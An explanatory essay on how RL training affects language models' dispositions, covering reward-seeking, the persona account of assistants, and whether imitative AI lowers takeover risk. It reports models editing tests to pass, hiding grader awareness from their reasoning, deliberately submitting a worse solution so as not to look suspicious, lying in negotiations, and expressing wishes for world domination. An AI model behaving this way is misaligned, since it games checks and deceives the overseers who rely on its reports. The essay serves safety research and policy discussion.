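The evidence of an increase in reward-seeking comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. The replication was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get the method right, had warned that a negative result might only mean that the documents hadn't worked. But Olmo may actually be less reward-seeking than o3, which would mean that RL doesn't always have this effect.

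### Why varied tasks could make it worse

Developers usually train a model on many kinds of task so that it learns general skills. Working out what the grader rewards helps with almost any task, so more varied training might favour reward-seeking over tricks that work on only one kind of task.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model could learn either a separate trick for each kind of task or a single habit of working out what the grader will reward. The habit starts 1,000 times less likely than any of the tricks. Training takes 1,000 steps, and each step adds 1% to the weight of every strategy that would have succeeded on that step's task.

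With only one kind of task, the trick and the habit both help on all 1,000 steps and grow about 21,000-fold, so the trick stays 1,000 times as likely as the habit. With a hundred kinds of task, each trick helps on only ten steps and grows by about 10%. The habit still helps on every step and grows 21,000-fold, so it ends up about 19 times as likely as any single trick.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. In that model, enough variety in the tasks will make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at first. The amount of variety needed roughly follows a power law.

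Both calculations are about idealized learners. In practice, RL can only strengthen what a model tries, and a strategy that is 1,000 times rarer gets 1,000 times fewer chances to be strengthened. A toy model from the research group Geodesic has "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which what a model eventually learns can depend on which strategies it explores first. If real training works this way, pretraining affects what a model learns during RL, because human text largely determines what the model tries first. Two models pretrained differently could then go through the same RL and end up with different dispositions.

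Researchers could test these ideas by measuring which pressures make a trait more common during real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for this and reports tests of it on different models and RL set-ups.

### Rewarding a model for cheating

The grader's mistakes also matter, not just the variety of tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, used RL to train two open models on programming tasks that a set of tests graded automatically. The models could edit the tests, and both learned to do that instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues, who had no part in the training, then compared each trained model with its original. Among other things, they measured how much a model's choice between two ways of writing a list shifted with the grader's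 preference. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

None of the invented documents mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than one specific trick. Before seeing these results, Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and wrote about it more openly.

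Developers unintentionally reward cheating. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems with their work. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

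In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated situations. According to the summary in persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, the wider misbehaviour included a desire for world domination and impulses towards sabotage.

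Nothing in a programming test rewards a wish to rule the world. One explanation is that the wish came from human writing.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, set out this explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). They think a model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots, and that later training selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. If they are right, much of what a model learned from people should survive RL, because RL mostly changes which character the model plays.

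The account predicts that training on any example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. Suppose the model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful programmer rather than a malicious one, and that a careful programmer leaves a security flaw in 1% of programs and a malicious one in 50%. Each example of flawed code then divides the odds by 50, so they fall to about 20 to 1 after one example and 0.4 to 1 after two. At that point, the probability that the Assistant is a malicious programmer is about 71%.

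Real models sometimes behave as if they did this calculation, though they don't do it explicitly. Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple requests began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers trained on the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code. Careful and malicious programmers would both write insecure code on request, so these examples gave no evidence about which kind the Assistant was.

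Developers who suspect that their RL tasks reward cheating can use the same idea, called inoculation prompting, by telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy, since models trained this way can still pick up bad habits.

Evidence also comes from models' internal activity, which researchers can split into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a feature that was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active after narrow training had made the model misbehave broadly. The misbehaviour got worse when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it.

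Other features support the more general claim that the Assistant comes from pretraining. Features found in a base model usually still work on the finished assistant. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activity of several assistants that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the assistants' base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When the researchers pushed a model along this direction, away from the Assistant, it seemed to stop identifying itself as an AI assistant.

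Evidence from everyday use is more mixed, because a model can keep a person's way of speaking without keeping the person's values. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans like sugar. While running a vending machine business, a Claude model told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It seems unlikely that a developer would reward this, so it probably came from imitation. In a shorter version of the account, Anthropic writes that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default".

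Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete their account is. They leave open whether a model has goals of its own apart from any character it plays, the possibility that worried Krueger and Kosoy. They also note that features left over from pretraining may be easier to recognize than new ones that RL creates. If so, researchers would find mostly human-like features even in a model that RL had changed a great deal.

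In one of their own examples, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a simulated business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. It is hard to tell why. RL may have taught it to pursue any goal ruthlessly, but human writing also contains many ruthless business people, and the instructions may have made such a character the most likely one for it to play.

The same goes for the results on o3. Human writing also includes many people who care only about their marks, so RL may have turned the Assistant from a conscientious employee into that kind of student. On that reading, both studies are right, and the late versions of o3 were still imitating a kind of person. This would be only slightly reassuring, because nothing would tie the student's behaviour to the developers' wishes once nobody was marking.

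### Bad characters without any RL

The insecure-code experiments matter for Cohen's proposal because they used ordinary imitation learning, without reward. The researchers trained the models to reproduce example answers, and the models generalized from these to a malicious character. An imitator trained on recordings of a carefully chosen household could have the same problem if a few of the recordings happened to suggest the wrong sort of person.

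Stories about AI are another source. Marks and colleagues describe giving Claude Opus 4 the opening of a thought about a secret goal and letting it continue. It chose making paperclips, the standard example in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's later training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model was playing an AI character, and people have written many stories about AIs with sinister plans.

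Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying how much the training text discussed AI that behaves well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave noticeably worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

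This is some of the best evidence that dispositions from pretraining can persist through later training, since the researchers controlled the pretraining instead of inferring its influence afterwards. But the models were small by commercial standards, and an effect that survives ordinary post-training of a small model might not survive an RL run like the one used to train o3.

Cohen's plan relied on finding suitable people to record, but developers can also write about the character they want. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin's replies. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI to the training data, especially for traits that few human characters have, such as being comfortable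 with being switched off.

### Can RL build a better character?

RL can also reward traits developers want. OpenAI reported in 2026 that RL on realistic situations calling for qualities such as truthfulness led to broad improvements on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in subject areas that weren't in its training and on separate alignment tests. It also got better at resisting prompts meant to give it a bad personality.

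Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

The result on GPT-OSS-20B is encouraging, but a reward-seeking model would also do well on tests of good behaviour if it expected it to earn a high score. The improvements Samyani and Jozdien found would be more convincing if the model also passed a test like the one Højmark and colleagues gave o3, in which honesty conflicts with the grader's preferences.

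When the reward gives little guidance, RL can change a model in very different ways. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had the small chat model Qwen3.5-2B rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the ratings as its reward. Most prompts were about the model itself, and some were moral dilemmas. Zhong did 60 training runs, half with one wording of the rating request and half with another. Within each half, every run used the same prompts in the same order.

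All 60 runs ended differently. One model claimed human-like feelings, another wrote like a loyal Party member, and a third produced hyphenated nonsense. The model had always identified itself as Qwen before training, but afterwards some versions claimed to be other AI models, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China.

Zhong describes this as a toy project, and RL may change the behavior of a 2-billion-parameter model much more easily than that of a large one. Still, the results fit the rich-get-richer idea, which predicts that small random differences early in training will grow into different characters. Some of the results resemble characters from human text, but the hyphenated nonsense does not, so RL can evidently push a model outside the range of people it learned to imitate.

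### How large the changes are

In the clearest experiments, RL with a grader that rewards the wrong thing moves a model towards serving the grader, while pretraining text can move the starting point either way. The size of the effect ranges from no detectable change in Olmo 3 to the 78-point difference in the late version of o3.

Percentages understate how much o3 changed, because a rate can't go above 100% or below zero. Swapping what the grader and the leadership wanted multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late version. For comparison, the documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining divided the odds of a misaligned answer by about 8. These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show that RL is stronger than pretraining, but they suggest that both effects can be large enough to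 matter in practice.

To test directly whether a better starting character prevents reward-seeking or only delays it, researchers would take several base models that differ only in their pretraining text, give each one RL on the scale that leading companies use, and measure the same dispositions throughout. This would be very expensive, and the companies that could afford it don't normally publish their intermediate models.

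Until then, the amount and kind of RL are probably the best guide. A model that has had a little RL on top of imitation is likely to keep most of the dispositions it learned from text. A model trained at length on varied, automatically graded tasks may keep the same vocabulary and many of the same internal features, but be honest mainly when it expects honesty to be rewarded.

### Does written reasoning stay readable and truthful?

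An imitator's written reasoning resembles the thoughts of a person working on the problem. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing directly keeps the reasoning in plain language or makes it match how the model reaches its answer.

Models' written reasoning has mostly stayed readable so far. Late in its RL run, o3 still explained in ordinary English why it was going to break a promise, although its reasoning also contained odd phrases like the one Carlsmith showed in his talk. The persona account doesn't clearly predict whether this will last. Marks and colleagues reason that written thoughts should stay legible if the model treats them as the Assistant's own, because a human-like character would think in human language, but that they need not if the model treats them only as a calculation that helps it produce the Assistant's answer.

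Readable reasoning can still be a poor guide to what the model does next. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it correctly concluded in its reasoning that the equation was true. It then answered that the equation was incorrect, before contradicting itself and apologizing. The researchers think the model has a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, which its reasoning didn't mention or overcome.

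Models can also reason about graders without writing it down. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of attempts the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it. The two versions mentioned graders at similar rates, so a developer who counted only those mentions in these tests could have missed the large change in how the model treated its promises. On other tests, however, o3's reasoning about graders became more common during the run.

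Anthropic has found similar behaviour in its own models and described it in system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Højmark and colleagues summarize three from 2026. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its written reasoning was truthful enough to reveal the deception.

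The May card for Claude Opus 4.8 is less reassuring about how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote guesses about what a grader would check and adapted its work to suit. But a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Awareness alone is harmless, as when a student knows an exam will be marked and still answers honestly.

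For Claude Fable 5, whose card appeared in June, Anthropic also tested whether this hidden awareness affected the model's behaviour. The model's internal representations distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from tasks that weren't. This distinction grew stronger during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. So at least some of its reward had come from taking the grader into account, including in ways that did not appear in its written reasoning.

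## Does building imitative AI first lower the overall risk?

Developers can build imitators first and add goal-directed training later, as they did with language models, or they can train capable agents from scratch, as they did with AlphaGo Zero. Starting with imitators is safer only if the total risk over both stages is lower than the risk of training agents from scratch. Even a fairly safe imitator can be the wrong thing to build first if it leads to a more dangerous goal-directed AI than people would otherwise have built.

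### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Bostrom considered a similar choice in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with whole brain emulation as the first stage. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he thought emulation would probably make the first transition to machine intelligence less risky. But someone might later build other kinds of AI, and he found the effect on total risk unclear. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* warns that people would have to get through two dangerous transitions, so the total risk could be higher.

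Suppose that building agents from scratch has a probability $r_0$ of ending in catastrophe. If imitators come first, let $r_1$ be the probability of a catastrophe during the imitation stage, $c$ the probability that someone later builds a powerful goal-directed AI anyway, and $r_2$ the probability that this later AI causes a catastrophe. Building imitators first is safer if

$$r_1 + (1-r_1)\,c\,r_2 < r_0$$

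Here are some made-up probabilities, with $r_0$ = 20% throughout:

| Effect of the imitation stage | $r_1$ | $c$ | $r_2$ | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a lot with later safety | 2% | 100% | 10% | 12% |
| Helps a little | 5% | 100% | 15% | 19% |
| Doesn't help | 5% | 100% | 20% | 24% |
| Makes the later AI more dangerous | 2% | 100% | 30% | 31% |
| Same, but the later AI may never arrive | 2% | 50% | 30% | 17% |

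If goal-directed AI is certain to follow and the imitation stage carries a 5% risk, building imitators first lowers the overall risk only if $r_2$, the risk from the later AI, is below about 15.8%. The imitation stage then has to remove about a fifth of the later risk to make up for its own. If the imitation stage carries only a 1% risk, the threshold is about 19.2%, so the result depends almost entirely on whether imitators make the later AI safer or more dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's case that imitators are probably safe is mostly about $r_1$, the risk from the imitation stage, so even if it is right, it can't settle whether building them first lowers the overall risk.

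Bostrom gave several reasons why emulations might make the second transition safer. They would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. Minds closer to its own level would probably find it easier to control. The group that built the emulations might also be far enough ahead to develop the new AI without much interference.

He also worried that research on emulation would produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's design without faithfully copying any person. Something similar has happened with language models. Developers built rough imitations of millions of writers and started turning them into agents before anyone had faithfully imitated an individual.

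### Agents with goals written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents should be much easier to make safe than agents trained by reinforcement learning. They use "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences.

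Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created. Each resident has a written backstory and a growing record of observations. The program uses a language model to select the memories that matter, draw general conclusions from them and plan the resident's day. One resident decided to run in a local election and spent the day persuading the others to vote for him.

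Developers of a language agent don't have to turn its goal into a score. In an earlier experiment, researchers who wanted an RL agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent could take the instruction in English, and its language model would interpret it as a request to stack the bricks, not to flip one.

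An RL agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One agent that learned to open chests in a world where keys were scarce kept collecting keys in a world with far more keys than chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to understand that spare keys are useless. They also expect its written plans to help people, or weaker AI systems, notice if it intends to seize power. The network that writes the plans would still be hard to interpret, but they point out that people's neurons are too.

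To estimate the benefit, they start from Carlsmith's figures for the risk from misaligned AI, assuming that AI capable of complex long-term plans arrives:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 10\%$$

The overall risk depends on the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third probabilities by ten and halve the second, which lowers the total risk to about 0.05%. With more modest reductions, they get 1.9%.

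Both figures already account for the chance that developers build some other kind of AI, which makes 0.05% very hard to defend. If other kinds keep Carlsmith's 10% risk, the total can be as low as 0.05% only if the chance of anyone building them is at most 0.5%, even if language agents are perfectly safe. For a total of 1.9%, that chance could be as high as 19%, which is more plausible, but only if language agents are perfectly safe.

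### What the critics said

Online critics of the argument mostly doubted that the language model inside the agent would remain an ordinary predictor. One expected developers to train it with RL to improve its performance, which would encourage unexpected strategies and might make its reasoning less readable. The critic also thought a sufficiently capable model would realize it was inside an agent and might steer the agent towards goals of its own.

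Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that a model that answers one prompt and then forgets it would have trouble doing this, because it would have to work out that the prompt came from an agent, form a plan, and store the plan where it could find it again but people couldn't. The critic answered that the prompt would reveal that it came from an agent, for example by listing ideas the model would naturally try and explaining why each had failed. The model also wouldn't have to store a plan if it could work out the same plan each time.

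The critic's forecast about training was right. Developers now train models heavily on agent tasks, and in experiments some of those models have taken their graders into account without writing about it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had recognized that poor performance might push developers towards RL. They suggested limiting RL to separate modules for narrow tasks, and improving agents' memory and tools instead of the language model's reasoning.

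Another critic pointed out that stored sentences don't have to mean what they appear to mean. A program could store the opposite of every task and reverse it before acting. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that anyone who knew how the program worked could translate the sentences back. That is true of code that people wrote, but it helps less if a network has learned its own way of using words.

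A commenter objected that training a language model to act as an agent, with rewards based on human feedback, could produce a dangerous system. Kirk-Giannini replied that he and Goldstein were claiming only that some ways of building a language agent are safer. The commenter answered that other designs might prove more useful or profitable. Kirk-Giannini's narrower claim is still plausible, but $r_2$ depends on which agents developers build, so a safer design lowers it only if they choose that design. Goldstein has also co-written work that is less hopeful about alignment in general. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend several challenges to the viability of alignment, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with people's.

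Yum (2024) objects in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* that making it easy to give a powerful AI a goal in plain English would make it easy for terrorists, criminals and hostile governments too. Even a mistaken belief that it had become easy might encourage them to try. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimates don't cover this risk because they leave out deliberate misuse.

Whether misuse reverses their conclusion depends on how much risk it adds. If language agents cut the risk of accidental catastrophe from 10% to 1.9% and raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe from 2% to 4%, the total would still fall by about half. Misuse would have to add about eight percentage points to cancel the benefit. Yum thinks the overall effect is more likely to be bad than good, but calls that part of the argument speculative.

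### Staying with language modelling

Brandes argued in 2023 that language models might be a relatively safe path to human-level AI. When OpenAI announced o3, Brandes wrote *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), which argued that laboratories should keep improving AI through "pure language modeling". Under this proposal, developers could still use some RL to make models helpful, provided it didn't greatly increase their abilities. They could also combine many calls to a model, as language agents do.

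The argument for building imitative AI first is that predicting human text puts little pressure on a model to exceed human ability, and none on it to plan ahead or deceive people strategically. If each call to the model only tries to predict the next piece of text, people can follow the larger process by reading the text passed between calls. Open-ended reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards planning and gives the model no reason to stop at human level. It also rewards written reasoning for the result it leads to, so the reasoning may come to carry information that people can't see.

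Yudkowsky's factoring example shows that prediction also rewards some superhuman abilities, so Brandes's claim of weak pressure is better than a claim of no pressure. Brandes also admitted to perhaps being too optimistic that companies would improve AI without making the underlying models more capable. The length of the first stage depended most on that assumption.

Christiano made a related argument in 2023. An agent such as AutoGPT, an early program that used a language model to pursue goals step by step, chose steps that a person would rate highly. Combining many such steps would let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which are less likely to be deceptive. He thought language agents might become as useful as people before developers saw any serious reward hacking. That hasn't held up well, since by 2026 models were doing long programming jobs and routinely taking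 unintended shortcuts to raise their scores.

In reply, one critic predicted that developers would get better agents by training them end to end in complicated environments, and that this would be among the worst ways to build them. Christiano expected such training to make only a marginal difference and offered to bet on it. Laboratories have since put much of their effort into this kind of training.

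However, Christiano saw little difference in safety between copying good reasoning steps and using RL to reward each step for how good it looks to an overseer. On this view, the important distinction is between rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes. A developer could switch from steps to outcomes without changing the algorithm, by changing only what gets rewarded.

### What the later agent inherits

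An agent trained entirely in a simulated world might be very capable but have learned nothing about bank accounts, passwords or what makes people suspicious. A language model's training text covers all of these. In Cohen's count of learning steps, the imitation stage completes the $h$ steps of learning about people, so the reckless team has only the last $d$ steps left to complete.

Developers can't simply remove this knowledge, because a language agent also needs it to understand its instructions. An agent must know what harm is to follow the instruction "Do not harm humans", but it could use the same knowledge to find a way around the instruction. Later training may determine which it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini show that imitation makes it easier to tell an agent what people want, which is an advantage over training from scratch, but they don't show that the agent will keep that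 as its goal.

Imitation probably also makes the agent arrive sooner. Without a pretrained model to start from, RL might have taken much longer to produce a general agent, which would have given safety researchers more time. But computers would have improved too, and Bostrom thought that more computing power was probably bad for safety, because developers could succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they had built. An agent trained from scratch in, say, 2045 might be more dangerous than one made from a language model in 2028, and any estimate of $r_0$ has to include that possibility.

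If imitators worked for ten years without a serious accident, that would give no evidence about whether later goal-directed agents will be safe, because people who expect those agents to be dangerous and people who expect them to be safe would both have predicted it. Politicians may still conclude that AI is safe and relax the rules just before developers add goal-directed training.

On the other hand, Christiano argued in 2023 that visible AI capabilities are a major driver of government action. Building imitative AI first might therefore make governments more careful by showing them how capable AI has become. Support for slowing AI grew in 2026, but people were reacting to models already trained with a lot of RL, so this is weak evidence of how governments would respond to pure imitators.

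### A first stage that explains instead of imitating

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also wants AI without goals to come first, but he doesn't want it to imitate people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe his alternative, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to explain its observations. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories and giving each answer a probability. When several theories fitted the evidence, the system would consider them all instead of confidently choosing one.

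Bengio distrusts imitation because people have goals, try to preserve themselves and sometimes deceive one another. An AI that learned to behave like them could acquire these traits, and would be more dangerous than a person if it were also more capable. Cohen's part in the proposal is consistent with his work with Hutter, because they argue only that accurate imitators probably wouldn't cause extinction.

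Suppose an employee writes to a customer that a refund went out on Monday. An imitative AI learns to write similar letters. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why the employee wrote that letter. It would learn about lying without producing lies itself, by considering whether the employee might be right, mistaken or hiding a delay. It would then estimate the probability that the refund really went out.

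Bengio and colleagues hope that such a system could help with research, including research on AI safety, and act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. The limit would have to be very low because risk accumulates over many actions. If an agent took 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a limit of about 0.001% per action, and the system would have to estimate such small probabilities accurately.

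If it worked, a Scientist AI could lower both $r_1$ and $r_2$. But someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal and then taking that action. The builder would start with an excellent model of the world. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also worry that goal-directed behaviour might emerge unexpectedly as developers improve systems that only answer questions. Bengio's first stage therefore needs as much protection from hastily built successors as an imitative one does.

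### Keeping the stages apart

Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to restrict AI agents that plan over the long term and to treat imitators separately. They fear that heavy restrictions on safer systems would delay the more important rules. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, go further, proposing that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They consider testing an inadequate substitute because a capable agent may have an incentive to deceive its testers.

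Such a rule is hard to write for models that begin as imitators and gradually become agents. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which inspectors might be able to observe without knowing how developers trained the agents. A rule based on training could instead limit rewards for the outcomes of long tasks. Either rule would have to set a threshold between an assistant that answers one letter for a shop and an agent that runs the shop for a year.

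Controls on computing power also become weaker once imitators exist. Suppose training a dangerous agent from scratch takes 100 units of compute, but turning a published base model into one takes 10. A limit of 50 units would stop the first project but not the second. Regulators would have to count the compute that went into the base model, or control who could obtain its parameters. Cursor's use of Moonshot's model shows how easily one company can further train a model that another company built.

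Some proposals from 2026 could lengthen the time between stages. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed giving the government power to block risky training. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

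A government that classed RL on long tasks as risky could use the power to block training to keep the stages apart. How much a wait helped would depend on what people achieved during it. In the table's fourth row, the later AI has a 30% risk, and the first order becomes safer once that risk falls to about 18%. This would take about three years if each year of safety research removed 15% of the remaining risk. One 90-day wait would reduce the risk only from 30% to about 29%, but a dozen would add up to nearly three years if developers didn't make up the lost time elsewhere.

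There may not be that much time. According to Forbes Australia, Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, it is too late to preserve a purely imitative stage at the leading companies. Governments could still try to delay the step from today's partly goal-directed models to agents capable of a takeover.

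Delaying work on agents can also add risk. In 2023 Christiano warned that if companies spent billions on language models and very little on agents, a small later investment in agents could produce a sudden jump in ability. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, later progress would slow by half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of safety work with powerful AI was worth about two days in 2023. On those figures, the half day gained later would offset the day lost earlier, and he advised against speeding up agents on purpose.

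A ban on goal-directed training that let base models keep growing would have the same problem. After five years, anyone who broke the ban could start with a much better model than today's and might need only a little RL to make it dangerous. Governments could reduce this danger by also limiting the size of base models, but that would restrict the imitators that Cohen and Hutter want left alone.
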